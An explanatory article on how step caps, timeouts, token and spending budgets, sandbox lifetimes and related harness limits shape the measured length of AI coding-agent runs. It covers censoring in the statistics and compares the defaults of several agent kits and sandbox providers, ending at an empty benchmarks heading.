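# How step caps, timeouts, budgets and context compaction set the length of AI agent runs

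## What an agent run is and what can end it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or web search, that let it act on a computer. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. A program called the harness, or sometimes the "scaffold", sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and sends back the results, repeating this until something ends the run. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both write and edit software, work this way.

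Companies and researchers now publish figures on how long agents work before they stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for instance, uses elapsed time as a proxy for how independently an agent works, but describes the proxy as imperfect. Run length can also depend on the harness, which limits steps, time, tokens and money. Any of these limits can stop an agent that would otherwise have continued.

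### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. Software in front of the model converts that text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary (often a short word or part of one). The model generates new tokens, which the software converts back into text. The result is either a final reply or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message that requests no tool.

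Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on top of Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file. In its first call, the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. In the second call, it asks to read the source file and the test file. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and every test passes. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence and requests no tools, so the harness ends the loop. The run takes four model calls and five tool calls.

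The prompt grows as the run continues. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole history with every call, so each prompt contains the previous one plus whatever has happened since. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for one request can fill this window. Many harnesses therefore shorten the history when the window is nearly full, which is called compaction.

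### Runs, steps and the trouble with "turn"

A step is one model call together with the tool calls it makes. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several pieces of work at once, also counts one model response as one step, however many tools it requests. The test-fixing job had four steps. The number of steps is a poor measure of the amount of work done, since a step that starts an hour of tests counts the same as one that lists a folder.

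A run is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops for any reason. A session is a series of runs that share one history. When the user replies to the agent's last message, the harness starts another run with the earlier material still in the prompt, so part of the context window is already full.

Run length means elapsed time unless steps or tokens are named, but elapsed time can be counted in different ways. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, a set of statistics on recorded coding-agent sessions, includes the time the model spends generating and waiting for tools, but not the human's wait afterwards. *Setting Limits*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, distinguishes clock time from working time, which excludes delays such as waiting for a person to approve a command. A twenty-minute wait for approval therefore adds to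 a run's clock time but not its working time.

Run length is also different from a time horizon, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR publishes. A time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, so it describes how hard the tasks are. An agent might take thirty minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

"Turn" is the most confusing of these terms because sources use it in two ways. In Anthropic's usage data, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, so a turn is a whole run. Bolin also uses the word this way. In Anthropic's SDK documentation, however, a turn is one pass through the loop, and the maximum-turns setting counts steps. UK AISI similarly defines a turn as a single model generation. The test-fixing job took one turn by the first definition and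 four by the second.

OpenAI's *Running agents* uses "turn" in two senses. It equates one run with one turn of the application, then lists "max-turn limits", which count model calls, among the things that can make a run fail. When The Decoder reported Anthropic's finding that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, it called the unit a "work step", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that a single model call takes that long. The figure covers the median run from start to stop.

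### What can end a run

A run can end in any of these ways:

- The model produces a reply that requests no tool, and the harness treats the work as finished.
- The model asks the user something.
- The user interrupts.
- The run reaches a step cap, a fixed maximum number of steps.
- A timeout expires, whether for one command, for a model request, for the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent's commands execute) or for the whole session.
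- The run uses up its budget, a maximum number of tokens or amount of money.
- The context window is full and the harness has no way of shortening the history.
- Something breaks: the program crashes, or the model produces output that the harness cannot parse.

The harness can't always tell the first two apart. Codex ends its loop at the first message without a tool request, and Bolin points out that this message may be a follow-up question instead of an answer. Distinguishing them requires reading the text, which Anthropic had Claude do for half a million completed runs in Claude Code. The most common reason Claude stopped, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Missing credentials or access accounted for 12%. These percentages are best treated as approximate, because the labels came from the same family of models as the agents being labeled and Anthropic could not read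 the conversations for privacy reasons.

Some stops only pause a run. If an agent needs permission for an action, OpenAI advises developers to hold the run in its current state and resume it once a person has decided, without counting a new turn. Whether the pause lengthens the run depends on how run length is measured.

A run ended by a limit or a breakdown can look like a failure of the model. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes an error that the harness raises when a run exceeds its step cap, and others for malformed output and tools that take too long. UK AISI's software scores runs that hit a limit in the same way as other runs, and they nearly always get "incorrect". Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether an agent got the answer wrong or ran out of time. *Async-RBench* avoids this problem by recording the score separately from the reason the run ended.

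How often a limit ends a run depends heavily on the circumstances. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents under a budget of 80 steps. In clean environments, 1.5% of runs ended at that budget or at a limit on text-only replies. The experimenters then put a permanent obstacle in the way, such as a read-only file system or a missing dependency, and gave the agents no tool for escalating the problem. This time 33.5% of runs used all 80 steps, and by the paper's criterion all of these runs had collected sufficient evidence before reaching the budget. Some of the longest runs in a data set may therefore come from stuck agents, and a higher cap would have lengthened those runs without getting more work done.

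### The earliest ending sets the length

Each possible ending has a time at which it would have occurred if nothing else had come first. The observed length of a run is the smallest of these times:

observed length = min(finish, question, interruption, step cap, timeout, budget, full window, breakdown)

Evaluators write such rules into their experiments. In a set of hacking exercises that *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines, an attempt ended when the agent submitted the correct answer, exceeded the context window or used 2.5 million tokens, whichever came first. A run can also reach two limits at once. In that case, according to *strands.types.agent*, a reference page for another agent kit, Strands Agents, the step cap always takes priority, followed by the cap on total tokens and then the cap on output tokens. The reason in the log may then be only one of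 several that applied.

Changing a limit has no effect if runs always end sooner for another reason. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark built on proposed changes to a library of formal mathematics, gave Codex 900 seconds per task, but no completed run took more than 300. Any limit above 300 seconds would have left those runs unchanged.

The time a step cap allows depends on the model's speed. If a harness allows 100 steps and each step takes 30 seconds, a run can last at most 50 minutes. A faster model that takes 15 seconds a step reaches the cap after 25 minutes, so its longest runs take half the time even though they have just as many steps.

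### What a limit hides

*The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard*, a medical statistics paper, defines right-censoring as the case where an event has not happened by some time *C* and nobody can follow the individual any further. The researcher wants to know the true duration *T* but observes only min(*T*, *C*).

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this to language models. They gave one model the same mathematics question several times with a cap of 4,096 tokens. One response was correct after 1,478 tokens and another was wrong after 3,032. A third was cut off mid-calculation at the cap, so we know only that its natural length was greater than 4,096 tokens. These were single responses without tools, but the same reasoning applies to agents. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats the maximum number of iterations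 an agent may spend on a task as a censoring time.

In an invented example, ten runs would last between 5 and 300 minutes if nothing stopped them. The table gives their recorded lengths, in minutes, under two time limits.

| Length with no limit | Under a 60-minute limit | Under a 120-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 60 | 70 |
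| 90 | 60 | 90 |
| 110 | 60 | 110 |
| 200 | 60 | 120 |
| 300 | 60 | 120 |
| Mean: 89.2 | Mean: 42.2 | Mean: 63.2 |

Doubling the limit from 60 to 120 minutes raises the mean observed length by about half, from 42.2 to 63.2 minutes, though neither the model nor the user has changed. The median rises only from 55 to 60 minutes, while the longest observed run doubles because it equals the limit. Changes in the harness therefore most affect figures about the longest runs, which are often the figures that attract attention.

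Censoring can also hide real growth in run length. If a better model took on bigger jobs and every run would last twice as long without a limit, the mean with no limit would double to 178.4 minutes. Under the same 60-minute limit, the observed mean would rise only 17%, from 42.2 to 49.4 minutes, because seven of the ten runs would now hit the limit.

If the log records which runs hit a limit, statistical methods can recover some of the missing information, since each of those runs is known to have lasted at least that long. These methods cannot show how much longer the runs would have gone, and they often assume that the reason a run was stopped is unrelated to what would have happened next. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers when that assumption holds for agents. It plausibly holds for a step budget that the evaluator fixes in advance, because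 the budget cuts off runs regardless of how well they are going. It fails when a run ends because the model's output could not be parsed, since the agent's own behaviour caused the stop, and the paper leaves such runs out of its scoring.

User interruptions are a problem for the same reason. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of them happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. People stopped these runs because of how they were going, so the runs they left alone are a poor guide to how long the interrupted ones would have lasted. *Understanding competing risks*, another statistics paper, explains that when several events compete to end something, it is usually impossible to tell from the data how the hypothetical times at which each would have ended it depend on one another. It also reports that some statisticians object to using hypothetical times because nobody can observe them. The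 minimum rule is therefore easier to justify for a 60-minute timeout than for a user's patience.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the run length exceeded by only one in a thousand Claude Code runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. An increase like this could come from changed limits in the harness, a better model, or users letting the model work longer, and all three can happen within the same few months.

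## Caps on steps, tokens and money

The simplest way to keep an agent from running forever is to cap its steps, tokens or spending. These caps interact, because the prompt grows with every step and longer prompts cost more. A cap of 100 steps always allows 100 model calls, but in the example below, a $3 cap allows either 25 or 94, depending on how the provider charges for text the model has already read.

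### How harnesses count

Anthropic's Agent SDK counts one step for each model response that requests tools, plus one for the final text-only reply. The test-fixing job from the previous section therefore needs a cap of at least four. With a cap of two, the harness would stop the agent after it read the files but before it edited anything. With a cap of three, the agent would fix the bug and the tests would pass, but the run would end in an error without a final report. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic counted only the steps with tool calls, so a cap of three would have been enough. It's unclear whether the software changed or only the documentation.

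LangChain's LangGraph kit lets developers lay out an agent as a graph of connected functions. LangChain describes a run as a series of "super-steps", in which functions run and pass their results to the next functions. In a simple agent, one function calls the model and another runs the tools, so each step with tool calls takes two super-steps. A limit of 25 super-steps would allow 12 of these steps and a final reply. Moving an agent to LangGraph from another kit and keeping the same cap would roughly halve the work it could do.

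Token budgets differ in which tokens they count. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted all input, output and reasoning tokens, but not the tokens used by a separate model that graded the answers. Because input tokens count, the agent uses up budget every time it rereads its own history.

Claude Code calculates the cost of a response from the token counts that arrive with it, so the response that reaches the spending cap still finishes and counts. Anthropic warns that spending can exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever any subagents (agents that the main one starts for parts of the job) spend before they stop. The Python edition of the SDK added a spending cap in version 0.1.6, according to the *Changelog*.

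A step cap can apply to each run while a budget applies to the whole conversation. In one mode of Claude Code, users can send messages while the agent is working. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its step cap, the harness starts a new run for that message and resets the step count. Spending carries over, and once it reaches the budget, later messages in the conversation end in an error.

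### What happens when a run reaches a cap

Most kits report an error when a run reaches a cap. Claude's SDK returns a result that names the limit and includes the cost, the number of steps and the session ID. A developer can use the ID to resume the session with its full history, so the cap works as a pause. Usage data would probably record this as two runs, even if the agent carried on with the same job.

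OpenAI's kit raises an exception called MaxTurnsExceeded. A user who posted *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* on OpenAI's forum could not retrieve the agent's output or the last tool result, even though some of the work appeared complete. When the user caught the exception and tried one more step, the kit raised it again. Tessl, which hosts documentation for software packages, lists details of the failed run among the exception's contents, so some of the work may be recoverable.

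LangGraph also raises an error, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* describes as a protection against infinite loops. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes an alternative, in which the developer's code checks how many steps remain, ends the run early and returns whatever the agent has produced so far. Developers could also use the last step to call the model without any tools, so that it can only answer in text.

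Whether the harness keeps unfinished work matters a great deal in coding benchmarks. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed recorded runs and tested the code after each command. After its own tests first passed, the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In a small research harness called mini-SWE-agent, it then submitted the code it already had in 80–87% of these runs. If a cap fell during these extra commands, a harness that submits the current code would usually lose nothing, while one that waits for the agent to declare itself finished would record a failure.

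### Default caps

Anthropic sets no cap by default, although it recommends a budget for agents in production. The OpenAI Agents SDK allows 10 steps, according to Tessl's copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0. LangGraph's limit is 25, according to an error message quoted in *refactor* (liqiang-fit2cloud, 2025), a change to an application built on LangGraph. LangChain acknowledges that complex agents may reach the default without being stuck in a loop, and gives 1,000 as an example of a higher limit.

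Researchers usually choose caps to suit their experiments. Yang and colleagues allowed mini-SWE-agent 250 steps. *CodeClash* (2025), a software engineering benchmark, allowed the same harness 30 steps and $1 for each round of editing. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an earlier research harness, limited each run to $4.

| Harness | Cap | Default or choice | Version or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
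| Claude Agent SDK and Claude Code | None on steps or spending | Default | 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 steps | Default | Version 0.6.0 | Tessl |
| LangGraph | 25 super-steps | Default | December 2025 | liqiang-fit2cloud |
| mini-SWE-agent | 250 steps | Experimenters' choice | Version 2.4.6, 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| mini-SWE-agent | 30 steps and $1 per round | Experimenters' choice | 2025 | *CodeClash* |
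| SWE-agent | $4 per run | Experimenters' choice | 2024 | *SWE-agent* |

Later releases may have different defaults. The low defaults would end most serious coding work early. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published runs from two models in two harnesses and found median lengths of 60 to 134 steps, depending on the model and harness. A cap of 10 steps would have stopped nearly all of these runs.

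### How cost grows with steps

Suppose the history starts at *s* tokens and grows by *g* tokens a step. The first step reads *s* tokens, the second reads *s* + *g*, and step *k* reads *s* + (*k* − 1)*g*. Over *n* steps, the extra terms add up to *g* times the sum of the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, so

input tokens = *n*·*s* + *g*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2

With *s* = 20,000 and *g* = 1,500, the model reads about 2.8 million tokens over 50 steps and about 9.4 million over 100. Doubling the number of steps more than triples the tokens read, because the model rereads the whole history at every step. The formula holds only while the history fits in one context window. In this example, the prompt reaches 168,500 tokens at step 100 and would fill a 200,000-token window about 20 steps later.

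Growth of 1,500 tokens a step is fairly high. In Kumar's runs, the average tool result works out to roughly 450 tokens, and the model's own output adds more. If *g* were 500, the model would read about 4.5 million tokens over 100 steps.

With the original numbers, the formula gives 46 steps for a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 103 steps for 10 million, so four times the budget allows only a little over twice as many steps.

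Prompt caching changes the bill considerably. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt, and when the next prompt begins with the same text, it charges a lower price for that part. The growing prompts of an agent run suit this well. Kumar's worked example uses prices of $3.00 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens, a ratio that is typical. Applying them to the example run gives these figures, leaving out the model's output and any surcharge for storing text in the cache:

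| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 2.84 million | 9.43 million |
| Tokens read from the cache | 2.74 million | 9.26 million |
| Cost without caching | $8.51 | $28.28 |
| Cost with caching | $1.10 | $3.28 |

At these prices, $3 buys 25 steps without caching and 94 with it. A $1.50 budget buys 61 steps with caching, so doubling the budget lengthens the run by only about 50%.

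Kumar's simulation suggests that savings of this size are realistic for coding agents. The cache supplied 98.6% of input tokens, and ignoring it overstated the cost about sevenfold on average. But Kumar assumed near-ideal caching. Real caches expire, and switching models mid-run means processing the whole history again at full price.

A spending cap therefore allows more steps when a provider cuts its prices or introduces caching, even if the harness and model stay the same. The research settings in the table may reflect this. In the *SWE-agent* experiments, the $4 limit ended runs at roughly 30 to 40 steps. In *CodeClash*, agents almost never reached the $1 limit within 30 steps, though some models often used all 30. The tasks and models also differed, so prices and caching may not explain the whole difference.

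### Subscription limits

Many people use coding agents on a flat monthly plan with a usage allowance instead of a charge per token. When a user exhausts the allowance, the provider stops accepting requests until the allowance resets, and the run halts mid-task. The harness has no control over this. The timing depends on the person's earlier usage, including in other sessions, so an agent might finish a job on Monday but stop halfway through the same job on Friday.

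A dollar cap in the harness is a poor predictor of this because it uses an estimate of what the tokens would cost. *Claude Code Exceeded USD Budget on Max?*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, recommends keeping the cap for work billed through an API key or a cloud provider and adding a step cap and a timeout.

Subscription limits complicate the statistics on censoring in a way that a fixed step cap does not. Heavy use exhausts an allowance sooner, so these limits probably cut off runs most often for the people who give agents the longest jobs.

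### Experiments that vary the cap

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested lower caps on coding agents. They first ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 without a cap in the Trae Agent harness, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests. They then repeated the tasks with caps at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's uncapped run lengths, which for Claude were 44, 52 and about 64 steps.

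The strictest cap saved the most money, but all three models solved noticeably fewer tasks, and Gemini's success rate collapsed. The loosest cap cut costs by a quarter to two thirds, while Claude and GPT 4.1 solved slightly fewer tasks. Gemini solved two more of the 100 tasks than it had without a cap. The paper attributes this to a moderate sense of urgency, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

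The savings depend on how one calculates cost. Gao and Peng multiplied token counts by list prices, with no discount for caching. At the loosest cap, Claude's input tokens fell by 24% but its steps by only 13%. With caching, the cost saving would probably be between 13% and 24%.

Setting a cap at a percentile also requires earlier runs without a cap. When *EET* (2026) used Gao and Peng's method for comparison, it took the percentiles from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks. *EET*'s own method for ending runs early cut model calls in Trae Agent by about 30% with GPT-5-mini, and the agent solved the same share of tasks. The method cut calls by only 8% in mini-SWE-agent, which made far fewer to begin with.

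McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI raised the cap, giving six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, well above the usual defaults. The extra tokens helped substantially on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions from many subjects. On two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, success barely rose compared with the largest budgets that evaluators commonly use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain on the same two benchmarks, but for an increase from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Most of the benefit there apparently comes before the budget reaches the top of the usual range.

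These experiments can't show how long an agent would work before stopping on its own. In one version, after each answer, the harness told the agent only that the answer had been saved and invited it to refine the answer or try another approach. This continued until the budget ran out or a second model judged at least three consecutive answers equivalent. Giving such an agent more tokens lengthens its runs by design.

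For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested older and newer models on hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 steps. Both groups improved with larger budgets, but the newer models improved more. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each equal gain took roughly twice as many tokens as the last. The cost per success fell at first, then rose as extra steps mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

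AISI also found that tasks which take people longer need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If newer models benefit more from a higher cap, raising the cap and improving the model together will lengthen successful runs by more than the sum of the two separate effects. It is then hard to tell how much of the growth in run length comes from the harness and how much from the model.

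### Telling the agent what remains

Yang and colleagues explain that researchers can work out the effect of a hidden cap from recorded runs, because the agent would have acted the same way until the cut-off. If the harness tells the agent how many steps remain, the agent may act differently before the cut-off, so researchers need new runs.

Gao and Peng tested caps with reminders in new runs, where the harness added the number of remaining steps after every tool result. They estimated the effect of a hidden cap from the uncapped runs, counting any run that exceeded the cap as having produced no patch (the set of code changes that the benchmark tests). At the strictest cap, 73 of Claude's 100 tasks would have ended without a patch under a hidden cap, compared with 16 under a cap with reminders. For GPT 4.1, the number fell from 71 to 26, and for Gemini only from 73 to 63. Claude still averaged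 41 steps under a cap of 44, but it handed in its work before the end much more often.

Their experiment with extensions is a better-controlled comparison. The harness announced the full cap to one set of agents at the start. It announced a lower cap to the other set, then granted the remaining steps only to agents that ran out. For Claude, the maximum was 52 steps in both cases, and the lower announced cap was 44. Across three models and two pairs of caps, the agents with the lower announced cap took 8% to 15% fewer steps in all six comparisons and solved about as many tasks. Since the maximum was the same, the difference in steps probably comes from what the harness told the agents.

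Telling an agent about its limits doesn't always make it finish early. The harness in *CodeClash* showed the step count and the money spent after every step, yet some models still often used all 30 steps. Yang and colleagues also report that prompts meant to make agents stop sooner did not work. They had more success with further training, in which they cut the model's own runs at the point where its tests had passed twice on the same code and trained it to submit there. The trained agent stopped by itself on new tasks and cost about 30% less, but they could not rule out a loss of quality.

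When reminders do work, they make the effect of a cap harder to see in usage data. If an agent hurries to finish at step 41 of 44, the harness logs the run as a completed task rather than one that reached the cap. Counting only the runs that hit the cap would therefore understate how much the cap shortened runs.

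## Timeouts on commands, sandboxes and sessions

A timeout limits elapsed time, whether the agent is working, waiting for a test or stuck, while step caps and budgets limit how much the agent does. Several timeouts usually apply at once, one inside another. A command runs in a sandbox, which may belong to a scheduled job or cloud session with its own limit.

A command timeout rarely ends a run, because the harness can report it to the agent, which can then try something else. If the sandbox expires, the agent loses the machine it was working on, and whether the run can continue depends on where the harness was running and what the provider saved.

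### Commands

According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a shell command in Claude Code has a two-minute timeout by default. The agent can request up to ten minutes, and users can change both limits. When a command times out, Claude Code usually moves it to the background instead of stopping it. The agent receives a message with the timeout that applied, a task ID and the path of the output file, and can do other work while the command continues.

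Simpler harnesses stop a command that runs too long. Anthropic's sample code for developers who build their own shell tool allows a command 30 seconds, then returns a one-sentence timeout message. The agent can react to this message but sees none of the output the command had already produced.

Claude Code also stops some commands at the timeout: commands that start with `sleep`, commands that run git, and compound commands it can't fully parse. A command line that contains a shell variable written as `${VAR}` counts as unparseable, so two agents could start the same 12-minute test and only one would get its results, because the other had written the command slightly differently.

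Moving a command to the background in Claude Code doesn't always keep it running. In an interactive session, a background command started by the main agent continues after the agent's final reply. If a subagent started the command and the main agent is waiting for that subagent, Claude Code stops the command when the subagent reports back. In the non-interactive mode that scripts use, background commands end shortly after the run's final result.

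Background commands also affect how long a run appears to last. If an agent edits for six minutes, starts a 12-minute test in the background and ends its reply, the run lasts six minutes and the test finishes between runs. If the agent waited for the test instead, the run would last 18 minutes, although the work and the total elapsed time would be the same.

One timeout in Claude Code can make runs longer. When the agent asks the user a multiple-choice question, the question stays open by default until the user answers. Users can set it to close after one, five or ten minutes without input. The agent then receives a message that the user may be away, and continues on its own judgement. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, so if many people turned this setting on, many runs could get longer with no change in the model. The timeout does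 not apply to permission requests, which wait indefinitely.

### Model requests

A call to the model can also hang. Anthropic's *Environment variables* gives a default limit of ten minutes for each request in Claude Code. Another timeout ends a response if no data arrives for five minutes, but it is off by default for users of Anthropic's own API.

When a request to the model times out, the harness receives the error, since the model hasn't finished its reply. The harness still holds the conversation, so it can send the same prompt again. The run loses only the unfinished response and the time spent on it. For example, a request that times out after ten minutes adds ten minutes to the run without completing a step.

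Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, a user who wrote a timeout of one million milliseconds (about 17 minutes) as `1e6` could accidentally get a timeout of one millisecond.

### Sandboxes

Developers often rent sandboxes from companies such as E2B, Modal, Vercel and Daytona. A sandbox can have a limit on its total lifetime, its idle time, or both.

E2B, Modal and Vercel all limit a sandbox's total lifetime to five minutes by default. Developers can raise this to 24 hours on all three, though E2B and Vercel require a paid plan. The default is shorter than the ten minutes that Claude Code allows for one command. If an agent starts a command with a ten-minute timeout under the default, the sandbox expires first. The agent then never receives the message that the command timed out, so a command's timeout only helps if it is shorter than the timeouts around it.

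Providers differ in what they save when the time is up:

- E2B destroys the sandbox by default, and nobody can recover its contents. A developer can choose to pause it instead, which saves both the files and the memory, including running processes.
- Vercel saves the files and installed packages and restores them when the sandbox next starts. As Sabic (2026), in *How Vercel Sandbox duration and persistence work*, explains, if the harness sends a command to a stopped sandbox, Vercel's software starts a new session and retries the command. The agent may notice only that its web server or test is no longer running.
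- Modal's *Sandboxes* recommends that developers who need more than 24 hours save a snapshot (a stored copy) of the files and load it into a new sandbox.

Where the harness runs matters as much as what the provider saves. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, an expired sandbox looks like a failed tool call. The harness still has the conversation and can start another sandbox. If the harness runs inside, it stops with the sandbox, and the conversation survives only if the harness had saved it to storage that outlasts the sandbox.

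A harness outside the sandbox also depends on a network connection, which can fail separately. E2B normally keeps a connection open for more than an hour but does not guarantee this. If the connection drops, the command keeps running and the harness can reconnect to it. A harness that treated the dropped connection as a failed command would report an error while the command was still running.

Providers with idle limits differ in what they count as activity. According to Daytona's *Sandboxes*, a sandbox stops by default after 15 minutes of inactivity, even if programs are still running. Only outside contact resets the timer, such as a remote login or a request to Daytona's interface for running commands. An agent whose harness runs inside the sandbox could therefore be working and still count as inactive. Modal's idle limit is optional, and a command that the developer started through its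 interface counts as activity. The same long test could therefore keep a Modal sandbox running but not a Daytona one.

Idle limits can cut off an attempt that is still making progress, so evaluators have a reason to remove them. Meridian Labs disables Daytona's idle stop by default in its evaluation toolkit.

### Job runners and cloud sessions

A job runner is a service that starts a machine, runs a scripted list of commands and then discards the machine. Software teams use job runners for automated tests, and they can run agents the same way. If a job reaches its time limit, the runner stops the harness and everything else on the machine. The agent has no warning unless someone has put the limit in the prompt. Only work that it has already copied elsewhere survives, such as code pushed to a shared repository.

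A cloud session also stores the conversation. In the sessions described in Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, the agent works on a machine that Anthropic runs, so the user can close the browser or laptop. Anthropic reclaims the machine after an unspecified period of inactivity. When the user reopens the session, Anthropic provides a new machine and restores the conversation, but not commands or subagents that were still running in the background. If the agent asks a question, the user can answer any time before the machine is reclaimed, and the session continues from there.

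### Current limits

The table gives the limits in the providers' documentation as of October 2026.

| Limit | Default | Longest setting | What happens | What survives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command in Claude Code | 2 minutes | 10 minutes, which users can raise | Usually moves to the background, and the agent gets a message | The command and its output | Anthropic |
| Model request in Claude Code | 10 minutes | About 25 days | The request fails | The conversation | Anthropic |
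| Claude Code cloud session | Idle limit, length not given | Not given | Anthropic reclaims the machine | The conversation, but not background work | Anthropic |
| E2B sandbox | 5 minutes | 24 hours on Pro, 1 hour on Hobby | E2B destroys or pauses it | Nothing, or files and processes if paused | E2B |
| Modal sandbox | 5 minutes | 24 hours | Modal ends it | Files, if the developer saved a snapshot | Modal |
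| Vercel sandbox | 5 minutes | 24 hours on Pro and Enterprise, 45 minutes on Hobby | Vercel stops it | Files and installed packages | Sabic |
| Daytona sandbox | 15 minutes idle | No limit | Daytona stops it | Files, and memory on some types of sandbox | Daytona |

Some of these limits have risen quickly. Vercel raised its maximum for paying teams from 45 minutes to 5 hours in September 2025 (Vercel, 2025), and has since raised it to 24 hours. It gave long-lived agent workflows as a reason in both announcements. Over the same period, Modal introduced the optional idle limit, which lets customers end sandboxes sooner (*Product updates*, 2025).

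Only one in a thousand runs in Anthropic's usage data lasted more than about 45 minutes, so few runs like these would have reached the old maximums. The five-minute defaults could cut off far more runs if developers forget to change them.

### Working around a short limit

The most direct solution is to extend the limit while the sandbox is running. Vercel and E2B allow this up to the maximum for the customer's plan. Deno, another sandbox provider, allows up to 30 more minutes with each request. The harness has to track the remaining time so that it sends the request before the sandbox expires.

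An agent can run a long command in the background and check on it later. Checking repeatedly, known as polling, uses a step each time. An agent that checks a 12-minute test every 30 seconds uses 24 steps, most of a 30-step cap, and learns almost nothing from most of the checks. If the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and the provider charges the cached price of $0.30 per million tokens from the previous section, each check costs $0.03 and the whole wait costs $0.72.

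Some harnesses avoid repeated checks with a tool that waits. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* includes one that returns only when a job finishes, so the wait takes a single step. Claude Code has a monitoring tool that runs a script in the background and passes each line of its output to the agent as it arrives, so the agent can react to an error in a log without repeatedly requesting the log.

One advantage of polling is that a check from outside can count as activity. An unattended 20-minute test in a Daytona sandbox could hit the 15-minute idle limit, but a harness that requested the test's status every five minutes would keep resetting the timer. Daytona also offers a request that only records activity.

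When work takes longer than a sandbox's maximum life, the developer can save the sandbox and resume it. E2B's 24-hour limit applies to continuous running, and pausing resets it, so a sandbox can run for much longer in total. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely by default, while Vercel's snapshots expire 30 days after their last use.

Sabic notes that saving a sandbox and stopping it between bursts of work can also cost less than leaving it on. Vercel does not charge for processor time while an agent waits for a model's response, but it does charge for memory throughout the session.

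Resuming a sandbox restores the machine, but it does not by itself make the agent continue. If the harness also stopped, something outside it, such as a user or a continuation loop, must restart it.

### How much work fits into a time limit

Suppose an agent needs 6 minutes to edit some code and 12 minutes to test it, and waits for each test before the next edit. Each cycle takes 18 minutes, so in a 60-minute sandbox the agent can complete three cycles and a fourth edit, but can't test that edit. Under Vercel's successive maximums of 45 minutes, 5 hours and 24 hours, the agent could complete 2, 16 and 80 cycles.

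Resuming a series of short sandboxes can recover most of the difference. Suppose the agent works through 24 one-hour sandboxes in a row, and the provider saves files but not running processes. In the first hour, the agent completes three cycles and a fourth edit. In the second, it tests that edit, completes two more cycles, makes another edit and spends the last six minutes on a test it can't finish. Each later hour goes the same way, for a total of 72 cycles. If the provider also saved running processes, the unfinished tests could continue and the total would be 80, ignoring the time spent saving and restoring.

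Background processes can raise the total further. If the agent starts its next edit while a test runs, and runs one test at a time, a test finishes every 12 minutes after the first edit. A 60-minute sandbox then has room for four tested edits instead of three. But the agent begins each edit before it knows whether the last one worked, so some of this extra work may be wasted.

Model speed also affects how many steps fit within a time limit. If a step takes 10 seconds of model time and 5 seconds of tool time, an hour allows 240 steps. With a model 2.5 times faster, model time falls to 4 seconds and a step takes 9, so an hour allows 400 steps, or two thirds more. A step cap allows the same number of steps at either speed.

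When a harness has both a timeout and a step cap, the model's speed can determine which one ends the run. Under a one-hour timeout and a cap of 300 steps, a slower model might run out of time at step 240, while a faster one reaches the cap after 45 minutes. The faster model's run is 15 minutes shorter but has 60 more steps, so someone who looked only at elapsed time would wrongly conclude that it had done less.

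The time spent running tools limits these gains. If tools took 5 seconds per step, even a model that responded instantly would complete only 720 steps an hour. If each step included a 60-second test, making the model 2.5 times faster would raise the total only from 51 to 56 complete steps an hour.

### Time limits in benchmarks

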